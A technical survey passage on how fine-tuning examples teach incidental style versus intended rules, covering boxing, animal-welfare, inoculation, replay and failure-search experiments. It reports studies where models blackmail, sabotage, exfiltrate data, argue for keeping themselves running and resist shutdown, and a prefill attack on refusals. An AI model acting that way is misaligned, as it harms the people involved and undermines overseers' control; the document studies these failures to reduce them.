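The ratio for the rule may also be low because the model has less information about ponds than about pensions, and so misses the strongest objection to digging a pond, rather than because the rule failed to generalize. The developer can check this by putting the rule in the model's instructions before fine-tuning. If the model then finds the strongest objection to only 55 per cent of the new advice, 49 per cent after fine-tuning is close to the best it can do.

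A high ratio can be misleading too, because a model that objected to everything would have one. So the developer should also count objections to questions that don't ask for advice.

The most informative prompts are those where the rule and the manner conflict, such as "Should I get a second cat? One sentence, please." A model that has learned the rule separately from the manner will mention in one sentence that the first cat may hate the newcomer. If it writes 300 tokens with bullets, the manner has overridden the request. If it writes one sentence with no objection, that suggests it learned to object only as part of the long bulleted answer.

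### Boxed answers that mostly stayed in mathematics

In at least one experiment, a format mostly stayed in the domain where the model learned it. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tried to teach a model to put every final answer in a box, using a typesetting command common in mathematics. They chose boxing as a simple stand-in for behaviour a developer might want everywhere, such as a customer-service assistant always naming its company.

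GPT-4.1 wrote 150 elementary word problems with short solutions, each ending in a boxed answer. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small model already trained as an assistant, for ten passes over these examples. They repeated the training with three random seeds and tested the models on new prompts in eight domains, seven of them non-mathematical, including gift ideas, food and technical help. In other versions of the training set, each solution began with an added sentence.

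| Added to the start of each training response | Non-mathematical answers boxed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.3% |
| A statement that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| The same statement, with the box itself left out of the loss | 97.4% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |
| "I always put my full effort into every question" | 44.5% |
| Other irrelevant sentences | 21.5% to 24.7% |

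The first row is evidence that format does not always spread. Every demonstration had a box, and drawing one requires no new knowledge, but the model boxed only about a tenth of its other answers. In Hewitt and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a model trained only on mathematics added hash signs and a number to most of its other answers.

The two models' starting points may explain the difference. Hewitt and colleagues trained a base model, which had no settled way of answering a request for gift ideas, whereas Qwen3-4B already had one. Boxes are also closely associated with mathematics in ordinary text, so "box the answers to mathematics problems" may have been easier to learn than "box everything", even though both rules fit the examples. These are guesses, since the experiments differed in several other ways.

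The figure of 10.3 per cent is also not a transfer ratio, which would divide the change in boxing outside mathematics by the change on mathematics prompts. Qwen3-4B probably boxed many mathematical answers before this training. If that share rose from 80 to 100 per cent, and the model had never boxed a gift idea before, the ratio would be about 0.5. The experiment shows that boxing stayed rare outside mathematics, which matters most to a developer who wants it everywhere, but it is weaker evidence about how much of the training effect carried over.

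Stating the policy led the model to box nearly all its answers. De la Fuente and Conmy suggest that once the model has written that it boxes its answers, it tends to continue in a way that is consistent with that statement. When they started a reply with the statement at test time, the model became more likely to use a box. This explanation also fits the result from training with the box left out of the loss, because that model was not directly trained to produce the box.

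The statement didn't have to come first. In a separate run, the researchers trained a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 750 examples with the statement spread evenly over the first five sentence positions. That model boxed 95.6 per cent of its non-mathematical answers.

If this explanation is right, the statement must have spread to non-mathematical answers too. Suppose the model boxed every answer that contained the statement and 10.3 per cent of those that didn't. To reach 94.5 per cent overall, it would have to write the statement in about 94 per cent of its non-mathematical answers. A fixed opening, as ordinary and incidental as "What a thoughtful question", would then have appeared in almost all of those answers and led the model to box them.

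### What the irrelevant sentences do to the explanation

De la Fuente and Conmy call the added statement a "reason", though it states a policy without explaining why anyone would follow it. They present the experiment as a deliberately weak version of teaching a model the reasons for its behaviour. The irrelevant sentences make that interpretation harder to accept, because the one about a larger set of problems raised boxing by 52 points without mentioning boxes, compared with 84 points for stating the policy.

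The researchers say they can't explain this, though they note that the sentence may encourage the model to treat any prompt as an exercise that needs a formatted answer. That is plausible for "a larger set of problems", but it doesn't fit the sentence about full effort, which raised boxing by 34 points.

A fixed opening may help regardless of its content, because a model that starts a reply the way every training response started may also be more likely to end it the way they ended. This would explain why all the added sentences helped at least a little, but not why some helped several times as much as others. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing the boxing rate in replies that contain the added sentence with the rate in replies that don't.

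Stating the policy added 32 points over the most effective irrelevant sentence and 73 over the least effective. Both effects are large, so the policy's content does seem to help, but how much depends on which irrelevant sentence is the right comparison. Without these comparisons, the researchers might have attributed all 84 points to the policy's content.

In another test, six large open models continued replies that began with a statement of a narrower policy, such as boxing only mathematics or only gift ideas. All six used more boxes in the category named, but some still boxed mathematics when the statement ruled it out. The test involved no training, so it doesn't show whether examples that state a narrow policy would teach a narrow habit.

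### Concern for animals

Boxing is purely a matter of format, but de la Fuente and Conmy ran a similar experiment on a richer behaviour, giving weight to animal suffering where it is relevant. They collected 500 everyday questions on subjects such as food, clothing, pests and pets, and GPT-4.1 wrote five answers to each using a short statement of principles. It then rewrote every answer twice, once to make the moral reasoning more explicit and once to replace the moral reasons with practical ones while keeping the recommendation.

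For example, a user asks whether there is any good reason to kill a harmless spider instead of moving it outside. All three versions recommend moving it. The first two mention that the spider may be able to suffer, while the third gives the practical reason that moving it avoids mess.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on 2,500 answers of each kind and tested it on 200 new prompts, which included roleplay, creative writing, coding and factual questions as well as advice. GPT-4.1 scored each response from 0 to 5 for concern about animal welfare. Models trained on either version with moral reasons scored higher than the untrained model and the one trained on practical reasons. On coding and factual science prompts, where animals had no natural place, the trained model answered normally, even though every training question had an animal angle and no example showed when to leave the subject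 out.

The comparison with practical reasons is less informative than it looks, because the score measures expressed concern, which the researchers had removed from those training answers. A model that recommended moving every spider outside for tidiness would score badly, even though its advice treated the spiders just as well. The experiment shows that a way of justifying advice can spread to new prompts, but not that moral reasons make the advice itself spread further. A separate score for whether each recommendation spared the animal would have tested the second claim.

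A third experiment, on self-preservation, tested behavior over several turns. The researchers trained a model on single replies that argued for keeping it in operation, then put it through 36 conversations about shutdown or replacement. Training on the replies with the most explicit reasons again had the strongest effect. In one conversation, the model was a university help-desk assistant and the user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, not a pitch. The model still recommended keeping itself available, so the trained content overrode a request about form. The comparison training set was a weak control, though, because its replies also argued for keeping the system running.

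### Demonstrations of good conduct and explanations of it

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, run by Anthropic, of whether demonstrations teach a rule, in this case not to harm people in pursuit of a goal. The researchers placed models in fictional jobs where they could get their way by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22 per cent of the time on average. The researchers then trained it on different sets of examples.

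| Training examples | Size, in tokens | Harmful option taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with the harmful option not taken | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with reasoning about ethics | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

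In the second row, training on about 10,000 transcripts of the right behaviour in situations much like the tests removed only about a third of the harmful choices. In the third row's transcripts, the assistant's choices were equally good, but it explained them more often. The researchers got these explanations by giving Claude instructions about matters such as openness and respect for rules when it wrote the responses, then deleting the instructions before training. The results were similar when every set had the same number of transcripts.

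The explanations probably account for much, but perhaps not all, of the difference. Claude wrote the plain responses without special instructions, so they were already close to what it would have said and left little for training to correct. The instructions may have helped partly by moving the responses further from Claude's habits.

The advice examples are better evidence that a rule can generalize. In these examples, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, whereas in the tests the model faces the dilemma itself and acts through software tools. Because the format and the model's role differ so much, it is hard to see how copying the examples' style could have produced the improvement. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out the last step, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written statement of its values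 (the constitution), the rate of harmful choices was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no training.

The researchers also ran a broader automated audit of other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like the tests did not improve the results, while the model trained on advice did best overall. The released models followed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included scenarios like the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained without such scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training so close to a test can hide a problem without solving it.

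Even the rule that Claude Sonnet 4 had already learned depended partly on a surface cue. In one of the sabotage scenarios, the model behaved much worse when the AI in the story was not named Claude.

### Teaching the rule through documents

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. With a large set of both, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through further training with reinforcement learning. Documents of this kind teach a rule without showing an assistant's replies, so they give the model no reply length, layout or closing hedge to copy. The model still has to learn those from later chat examples.

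Training on the documents had limits too. Afterwards, a model gave one answer when asked what Claude thinks and another when asked what it thinks itself. It had learned facts about Claude without fully applying them to its own behaviour.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a less successful attempt. The company trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which AIs choose a good action, and another copy on documents in which they choose a bad one. A third copy was trained on neither set. All three then went through the same reasoning training, without any safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies scored in the expected order. The differences were smaller on questions slightly less similar to the documents. On realistic chat tests, the two document-trained copies mostly scored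 alike, and on tests where the model acts as an agent, all three scored about the same on average.

The documents in OpenAI's experiment also explained why the AI avoided the alternative action, so including reasons isn't enough. The experiments differ in too many ways to identify what would be enough, but their results conflict less than they first seem to. Blackmail was the only chat test on which the copy trained on good conduct clearly did better than the copy trained on bad conduct. A developer who used only that test would have judged the documents more favourably than the full set of tests supports.

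Model Spec Midtraining, the method Li, Wichers and colleagues used in their cheese experiment, trains a model on documents that explain a set of values before it is trained on any demonstrations. In that experiment, the documents determined which of several possible rules the models learned from identical examples.

Li and colleagues also applied the method to Qwen3-32B, using a philosophy centred on impermanence. Claude wrote the demonstrations, answering a range of prompts from that point of view. De la Fuente and Conmy tested two of the released models in fictional scenarios where a model could let someone die or secretly copy out data for its own ends. The untrained model did so about 40 to 46 per cent of the time.

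| Training | Letting someone die | Copying out data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 4.7% | 20.0% | 12.3% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 8.7% | 0.0% | 4.3% |

Demonstrations alone produced most of the improvement. Adding the documents lowered the average further, but only in one of the two scenarios. The documents more clearly helped the behaviour last. When de la Fuente and Conmy trained both models further on harmless, unrelated examples, the model trained without the documents lost up to 88 per cent of its improvement, compared with up to 39 per cent for the model trained with them. They ran this further training only once for each model, so the exact figures are uncertain.

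Training aimed at particular failures can have effects beyond the benchmarks used to develop it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devise training to reduce ten problems, including deception and flattery. Each agent worked on one problem at a time and tried to improve results on several benchmarks for it at once. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and in multi-turn audits. Using several benchmarks may have kept the agents from fitting the quirks of any single one.

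Developers still can't count on such results. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, on behalf of an Anthropic research team, that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement, not a measurement, but it comes from a company that has worked hard on the problem and published some of the best results.

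### When an incidental feature harms the rule

A feature can spread widely without making a model any worse at its task. Shuieh and colleagues trained models on sets in which 10 or 90 per cent of the examples had a misleading pattern, then measured accuracy on more varied questions. They compared SFT with two kinds of preference training, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which uses responses labelled individually as good or bad rather than compared in pairs. They used three Llama models and nine kinds of pattern, for a total of 162 trained models.

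Preference training did better on mathematics, but SFT did better on most of the questions about documents, scoring about 40 to 48 per cent on some of them, against 30 to 34 per cent for DPO and KTO. The researchers suspect that preference training puts too much weight on any word that separates good responses from bad ones. SFT has no bad responses to compare with, so an SFT model learns such a word as just another feature of the text it has to reproduce.

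Raising the share of misleading examples from 10 to 90 per cent had very different effects depending on the pattern. In one mathematics set, where the correct solutions all contained a common word such as "the" or "number", accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. It fell sharply in one document set, where the preferred response was always "no answer".

The difference makes sense, because a model can still add correctly when it writes "the", but a reply of "no answer" takes the place of an answer. Another mathematics set limited the correct answers to numbers from 1 to 5. In a published example, the prompt does this by having the model divide its result by 20 at the end. The model still has to do the arithmetic, so learning this pattern needn't interfere with learning the task.

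The opening praise in the invented advice set is like the extra word, since it wastes the reader's time without preventing an objection. A strict 40-token limit would be more like "no answer", because the objection might not fit. Counting how often an incidental feature appears can't distinguish the two cases. Shuieh and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their results don't show how often the models reproduced the patterns on new questions.

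### The same examples on different checkpoints

How far a rule spreads also depends on which model the developer starts from, even when the choice is between checkpoints (copies saved at intervals) from the same pretraining run. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested checkpoints of OLMo 3 and found that how they generalised could change abruptly while their scores on standard benchmarks stayed steady.

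One of their tests gives the model a few sums whose answers happen to be 1, 2 and 3, followed by a sum whose answer is 8. A model that follows the pattern writes 4 instead of 8. The 32-billion-parameter version got 81 per cent of these questions right after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, none after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion.

Fine-tuning results varied in a similar way. The researchers trained a series of checkpoints on insecure code, which can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Some checkpoints became more likely to choose such answers, and others became slightly less likely. The code was the same each time, so the direction of the effect must have depended on the checkpoint.

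They also gave two checkpoints the same ordinary assistant training, using 49,000 general examples and 1,000 about safety. They then attacked both models by writing the first words of a harmful answer and letting the model continue. The checkpoint taken after 4.5 trillion tokens withstood 53 per cent of these attacks, while the one taken after 4.9 trillion withstood only 21 per cent. This is close to a direct test of whether a model has learned the rule or only the style of refusing, because a model that has learned only to open with a refusal has no defence once someone else has written the opening. The same examples seem to have taught the earlier checkpoint more than how to open a refusal, but to have taught the later one little beyond that.

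Wen and colleagues chose these two checkpoints because one did well and the other badly on their earlier tests, so two checkpoints picked at random would probably differ less. No checkpoint was consistently good at generalising either, since its performance on one dataset often did little to predict its performance on another. A transfer ratio therefore depends on both the examples and the model, and a developer who moves the examples to a new model needs to measure it again.

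### Which features travel

Features that can fit any reply seem to generalize most easily. Every reply has an opening, a length and a tone, so a habit in any of these can appear whatever the subject. A feature already tied to one subject is more likely to stay there, as boxes did in mathematics. The starting model also matters, because an assistant with settled habits may not pick up a new format that a base model would.

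Rules generalize further when the training gives the model some way to tell where they apply. Explanations in the responses can do this, and so can documents that describe the values behind the rules. Contrasting examples can also help, as they did when Murray and colleagues added true inventions to Tülu 3's data. None of these methods is reliable, and the evidence for explanations is weaker than it first appears, because an irrelevant sentence produced much of the same effect in the boxing experiment.

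It is harder to say whether style usually generalizes further than the rule, because most researchers score only one of them. De la Fuente and Conmy counted boxes, and Kutasov and colleagues counted harmful choices. Two earlier experiments scored both. In the one with an invented marker word, the style of the examples was common even in responses to prompts without the marker, while the harmful behaviour appeared mostly when the marker was present. Heimann and Jacob's model learned to reproduce citations almost perfectly, but its answers improved only a little. Both results suggest that style generalizes further, but neither experiment tested new domains. The first compared prompts with and without the marker, and the second concerned facts within a single domain.

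A direct comparison would take little work. To fill in the table for the invented advice, researchers would need to run only 100 prompts from the trained domains and 100 from new ones, before and after training the model. Until they publish such figures for several rules and models, it is reasonable to expect a general feature of style to spread further than a conditional rule, but not to assume that it will in any particular case.

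## Writing and checking examples so that less of their manner is taught

Zhou and colleagues deliberately gave LIMA's 1,000 responses a uniform tone, and in their early experiments a consistent format generally improved the model. But the model followed that format so closely that it congratulated a parent who had come with a problem. Anyone writing a small set of examples faces the same conflict, because a model learns more easily from uniform examples but also learns whatever is uniform in them.

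The conflict is milder for most developers than it was for LIMA, which started from a base model. A base model can write in many ways, so consistent examples help train it to use one. An existing assistant already has a consistent manner, so a developer who only wants to add a rule can leave it unchanged.

A developer may also want some features in every reply. A tax office, for example, might want plain words, and uniform examples are a good way to teach that. But the right length, layout and amount of hedging usually depend on the request.

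### Varying the manner with the request

Varying the manner of the examples works better when the variation follows the content than when it is random. Suppose a developer tosses a coin for each of the 200 pieces of advice to decide whether to use bullets. Nothing in the request predicts the bullets, so the model gets its lowest loss by using them about half the time, whatever the user asks. Tülu 3 learned "I hope it is correct" in this way, at roughly the rate in its data. If bullets appear exactly where the content is a list, a model that attends to the content lowers its loss by one bit per example, or 200 bits over the set, so training favours choosing the layout to suit the content.

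Hedges in the examples should match the model's own uncertainty. Before training, the developer can ask the model each question several times, as Eikema and colleagues did, and keep a hedge only where the answers disagree.

Little direct evidence supports varying the style of assistant replies. The closest comes from *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), which trained two small models to classify what a speaker wants. Varying the style of the synthetic training dialogues helped both models, while varying the topics helped only one, and only a little. The researchers believe that varied style keeps a model from associating a way of writing with a particular class. Asking for varied styles during generation also worked better than restyling the dialogues afterwards. But these models were trained to classify the varied text rather than write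 it, so the result applies to assistants only by analogy.

Varying several features at once leaves few examples of each combination. In a set of 200, three lengths and three layouts make nine combinations of about 22 examples each. If half the examples in each combination also contain a justified hedge, only about 11 have the same length, layout and hedging. A developer with so few examples should vary the features most likely to do harm, such as a length that leaves no room for the objection.

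### Adding examples where the rule does not apply

The 200 pieces of advice never show the model when to leave out an objection. Adding questions that don't ask for advice, with ordinary answers, shows it when to do so. The new questions need to resemble the old ones on the surface, so if every request for advice begins with "Should I", some of the new questions should too.

Suppose $n$ examples beginning with those words contain an objection and $m$ do not. A model that relies on the wording alone can do no better than object at the average rate, which costs it

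$$n\log_2\frac{n+m}{n} + m\log_2\frac{n+m}{m}$$

bits compared with a model that can tell the two kinds apart.

| Contrasting examples added to 200 | Cost of relying on the wording | Cost per added example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 bits | 5.8 bits |
| 50 | 180 bits | 3.6 bits |
| 200 | 400 bits | 2.0 bits |

The first few contrasting examples have the most effect. This fits the ship-trading experiment, where replacing 2 per cent of the demonstrations greatly changed the models' behaviour, and the experiment in which accepting some true inventions made Tülu 3 less likely to reject others.

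Adding harmless examples of any kind is a weaker remedy. *Conditional misalignment*, a post on LessWrong, examined models trained on insecure code. Even when only 5 per cent of the training data was insecure code, the models gave harmful answers when asked to format a response as a Python string, which resembled the code they had trained on. Training on harmless data afterwards had the same weakness. Testing only on ordinary prompts could miss a habit like this, so contrasting examples should include the cues that might trigger it.

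The main drawback is the work of finding good near misses. They may also teach the model to hold back. After seeing many plain answers to "Should I" questions, it may leave out an objection that a user needed.

### Naming the unwanted trait in the training prompt

Sometimes a developer can't easily rewrite the responses, perhaps because there are too many. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing the prompts instead. The developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, trains on the unchanged responses, and removes the instruction when deploying the model.

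They tested this by training GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary training, the model used both Spanish and capitals on unrelated prompts. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often still in capitals. When the training prompt asked for capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish with hardly any capitals. In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Adding the Spanish instruction to the Spanish half produced a model that reliably answered in French.

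The method probably works because the instruction makes the trait less surprising. Suppose an instruction to open with praise raises the probability of "What" from 0.01 to 0.60. The gradient then shrinks from −0.99 to −0.40, which puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves without the instruction. Tan and colleagues' tests support this account. An instruction that described the flaw in insecure code prevented much of the broader harm, while a similarly worded one that didn't mention the flaw did not.

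A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that the more strongly a prompt brings out the trait before training, the better it suppresses the trait afterwards. A developer can therefore compare several instructions without any training runs. This should be easy for praise and bullets, since any current assistant can produce both when asked.

Inoculating with an instruction is harder when the model can't or won't show the trait on request. For these traits, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replaced the instruction with a small set of removable weights. They trained these weights on the unwanted trait, froze them, and attached them while training a second set on the real examples. They then discarded the first set. Across nine tests, this method gave some of the best combinations of suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping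 the wanted one, but the margins of error were wide. Versions that suppressed the unwanted trait more usually kept less of the wanted one.

Inoculation has three main drawbacks:

- **The trait can come back.** Riché and colleagues found that prompts which share the instruction's keywords or structure, or even negate it, can bring the trait back. If the same holds for style, a user who writes "Don't open with praise" might get praise. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) adds that the prompts most likely to do this put the model in an internal state like the one it was in during training, and that similar wording is a worse guide. Its evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours.
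- **The rule can become tied to the instruction too.** Riché and Warncke (2026) showed in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that a fixed training prompt can stop a wanted trait from appearing without it. Rewording the prompt from one example to the next sometimes brings the wanted trait back, but Riché and Warncke found that it often weakens the suppression of the unwanted one.
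- **Suppressing a fault doesn't supply the right behaviour.** *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tried to stop models from affirming users' false claims, and the models rarely went on to correct them. An instruction to name only the usual objection would be no better at teaching a model to find the strongest one.

A newer version, described in *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), addresses the first two drawbacks by adding the fixed instruction only to examples that show both traits. Clean examples, which show only the wanted trait, get varied prompts, including neutral ones, unrelated statements and requests for the opposite of the unwanted trait. The model therefore sees the wanted trait under many prompts, and it sees instructions similar to the fixed one paired with responses that lack the unwanted trait. This method requires clean examples, and a developer who can write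 enough of them may not need inoculation.

### Having the model rewrite the examples

Inoculation leaves the responses unchanged. Another approach is to have the model being trained, called the student, write or rewrite them. The result is called on-model text, as opposed to off-model text, which comes from a person or another model. On-model text already has the student's usual openings, lengths and layouts, so training on it should change those features very little.

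de la Fuente and Conmy compared the two kinds of text in their experiments on concern for animals and on self-preservation. GPT-4.1 wrote the first version of each response. Then either GPT-4.1 or the student, Qwen3.5-4B, rewrote it to make the reasons more explicit. After training, the researchers measured the trait and also tested the student on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

Before training, the student scored 73 to 74 per cent on GPQA. After training on its own rewrites, it scored 67 per cent in the animal experiment and 69 per cent in the other experiment. Training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5 lowered its score to between 57 and 60 per cent. Rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model related to the student, lowered the score no more than the student's own did. This suggests that the size of the drop depends on how close the text is to the student's own writing, not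 on how able the writer is.

But the student's rewrites taught both traits less strongly than GPT-4.1's did. Training on text unlike the student's own probably changes the student more, both in the trait and in everything else. A small model may also write weaker reasons, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

The damage also depended on the test. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the two kinds of rewrite made no clear difference, and on a mathematics test both lowered the score. The researchers didn't count bullets, openings or hedges, so it is still an inference that on-model rewriting passes on less incidental style.

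### Mixing in the model's own answers

The developer can also keep the off-model examples and add replay, meaning the student's own answers to unrelated requests. De la Fuente and Conmy tried this with Qwen3-32B and the demonstrations based on a philosophy of impermanence. They combined 9,963 demonstrations written by Claude with 2,956 answers by Qwen to generic instructions, making replay about 23 per cent of the examples. The last column shows how often the model took a harmful action in the two fictional scenarios, about letting someone die and copying out data.

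| Training | GPQA | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40–46% |
| Claude's demonstrations | 48% | 2–3% |
| Demonstrations written by Qwen itself | 61% | 12% |
| Claude's demonstrations, with replay mixed in from the start | 69% | 4% |
| Claude's demonstrations, with replay afterwards | 71% | 41% |
| Claude's demonstrations, without the 5% of tokens that most surprised Qwen | 63% | 4% |

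Mixing in replay from the start kept nearly all of both benefits. Adding it afterwards restored the score on GPQA, a science test, but undid the training, though that result comes from a separate set of runs. When Claude Sonnet instead of Qwen wrote the replay answers to the same generic instructions, the GPQA score was 39 per cent in a single run, against 72 per cent with Qwen's answers. The extra examples of ordinary behaviour therefore had to be in the student's own words.

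Part of the lost score came from questions the model never finished answering. After one version of the training without replay, it gave a final answer to about 71 per cent of the questions, down from 98 per cent before training. With replay, the share was about 96 per cent.

The remedy in the last row takes little work and leaves the text unchanged. The researchers scored every token in Claude's responses with the untrained Qwen and left the most improbable 5 per cent out of the loss. In the invented advice, this would probably remove "What" at the start of the praise. It might also remove the word that determines which objection the model raises, since a low probability doesn't show whether a token carries style or the rule. Combining this method with replay led to more harmful actions than replay alone (14 per cent compared with 4 per cent).

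### Taking the reasoning from one model and the style from another

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, divided the writing of each response between two models. They call words that help to solve the task capability tokens, and words such as "wait" and "okay, let's see" style tokens. Their method, TESSY, takes capability tokens from a stronger teacher model and style tokens from the student:

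1. The student writes up to 20 tokens.
2. A small classifier finds where the stylistic phrase ends and discards the rest.
3. The teacher continues from there, up to 20 tokens at a time, until a second classifier finds that the text has turned from problem-solving to style. It discards the text from that point on.
4. The two models take turns until the reasoning is complete, and the student then writes the final answer.

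Huang and colleagues used the method to train Qwen3-8B on programming problems, with GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher. The classifiers learned from reasoning passages in which the teacher had marked the stylistic phrases.

| Source of the training responses | LiveCodeBench-Pro | OJBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 25.4% | 18.8% |
| Teacher alone | 22.1% | 8.7% |
| Student, shown the teacher's answer | 19.3% | 14.2% |
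| TESSY | 36.7% | 25.4% |

Training on the teacher's own solutions made the student worse at programming, while training on TESSY's solutions made it much better, even though the teacher wrote more than three quarters of the tokens in them. A plausible reason is that TESSY's solutions matched the student's style. Consistent with this, TESSY's advantage over teacher-only data was about 17 points when the teacher was GPT-OSS-120B but only about 1 point when the teacher was from the student's model family.

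Style may not explain the whole difference, because TESSY also changed the quality of the data. Within a limit of 40,000 tokens, its accuracy on OJBench problems was 11 points higher than the teacher's. The student's habits seem to have led the teacher to stop reasoning sooner. Having the student write everything isn't always safe either, since those responses also made the student worse (third row).

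TESSY is slower than ordinary generation and needs a clear boundary between style and substance. Programming traces may have such a boundary, although Huang and colleagues cite evidence that the word "wait" sometimes helps a model reason. The boundary is less clear in advice, where "unless you have kidney disease" looks like a hedge but changes what a reader should do.

### Counting before training

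A developer can find some faults before training by tallying the first three words, last sentence, length, layout and hedges of the responses to each type of request. Totals for the whole set can hide a pattern concentrated in one type. In Tülu 3's data, one closing phrase appeared in a tenth of all responses but in 93 per cent of the answers to two-part mathematics problems.

It helps to run the same counts on the answers the assistant gives to the same requests before fine-tuning. If it already uses bullets in 70 per cent of its advice, examples that use them at the same rate teach it little, but examples that always use them would teach it a new habit.

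Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes checks of this sort on the demonstrations for Beam, the company's first open-weight model. Within each cluster of similar prompts, Reflection kept at most three copies of any identical prompt. It cut conversations off where the assistant first repeated a response word for word. For requests that depended on current events, live data or tools the model didn't have, it removed responses that gave a guess instead of stating that the information was unavailable.

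In Kang and colleagues' experiments, training on answers a model hadn't learned taught it to guess, so removing guesses should help, though Reflection doesn't report how much it did. The filter works only when the request makes it obvious that the model lacks the answer, as a question about today's weather does. It would miss a confident guess about where a minor chemist was born. For factual answers that should come from what the model has already learned, Reflection often had an earlier version of the model write the demonstrations, which reduces the risk of teaching it to state facts it never learned.

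A developer can count only the features they think to look for. OpenAI, for example, could filter creature words out of its data only after it knew to look for goblins. A developer can also read the examples and try to predict what else they might teach, but Ye and colleagues found in November 2026 that this is hard.

The study's main figures make prediction look easier than it was. Machine-learning researchers were right 63 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 86 per cent, against 50 per cent for guessing. Guessing scored that high because participants chose from a list of eight behaviours and most datasets caused several of them. If only the behaviour each dataset was built to cause counts as correct, the researchers were right 21 per cent of the time and the model 57 per cent, against 12.5 per cent for guessing. About 67 per cent of the datasets made a model resist being shut down, so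 someone who always gave that answer would have beaten the researchers. That answer also accounts for most of the cases where the model correctly named a behaviour other than the intended one. However, the researchers spent a median of only 2.6 minutes on each dataset and usually looked at 10 of its roughly 150 examples.

A developer has no list of possible side effects to choose from. In a separate test on the full collection, Claude Opus 4.8 suggested four for each dataset without seeing a list, and on 19 per cent of the datasets none of the four matched. Asking a model costs very little, so its suggestions are worth using as things to test for after training, but they don't replace the tests.

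### Searching for failures after training

Ordinary tests cover the failures a developer expects. Murray and colleagues built SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures) to find others. It starts from a written description of a failure, such as "objects when the user didn't ask for advice", and from a large stock of prompt attributes, which are short descriptions such as "the query is about cars". It then works in rounds:

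1. Draw up to five attributes at random and have a language model write a prompt that fits all of them. Do this about 360 times.
2. Collect the tested model's responses, and have a judge score each from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the failure.
3. Keep the highest-scoring prompts from this round and earlier ones.
4. Give each attribute $a$ a weight equal to the total score of the kept prompts that used it:

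$$w(a) = \sum_j s_j \cdot \mathbf{1}[a \in A_j]$$

5. Draw the next round's attributes in proportion to these weights, and continue until the scores level off, usually after 5 to 15 rounds.

Here $s_j$ is the score of kept prompt $j$, and $A_j$ is the set of attributes that produced it. Suppose "begins with 'Should I'" was used in three kept prompts scoring 90, 80 and 75, and "is about gardening" in one scoring 75. Their weights are 245 and 75, so the search will draw the first attribute more than three times as often as the second. Murray and colleagues usually ran 15 searches in parallel, because each tends to settle on a different kind of failure.

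They then used TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features) to look for the cause of a failure in the training data. As preparation, a language model writes ten attributes for every training prompt and ten for every response. The program converts these into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar, and groups the prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters. For each failure, it then takes four steps:

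1. One judge describes the faulty response in ten attributes without knowing what the fault is. A second judge, who does know, picks the three most responsible for it.
2. For each of those three, find the 1,000 most similar response attributes in the training data.
3. Take the prompts that belong to those responses, and count how often each cluster of prompt attributes appears among them.
4. Compare these counts with the attributes of the prompt that failed. The one whose cluster has the highest count is the likely trigger.

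The first judge is not told what the fault is, because a judge who knew tended to restate it in descriptions like "didn't follow instructions", which would match nothing useful in the data.

TURF's counts show which kinds of prompt tend to accompany the fault, but the developer still has to check how often those kinds of prompt have faulty responses. To test whether those examples cause the fault, the developer has to change them and train again. This took a lot of compute for Tülu 3's 940,000 examples but takes little for 200. A set of 200 also needs a narrower search than the nearest 1,000 attributes, because its responses have only 2,000 in total.

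If reinforcement learning is to follow, the developer can also estimate which habits it will strengthen. Reflection models this with an equation for the log-odds $L$ of a behaviour:

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

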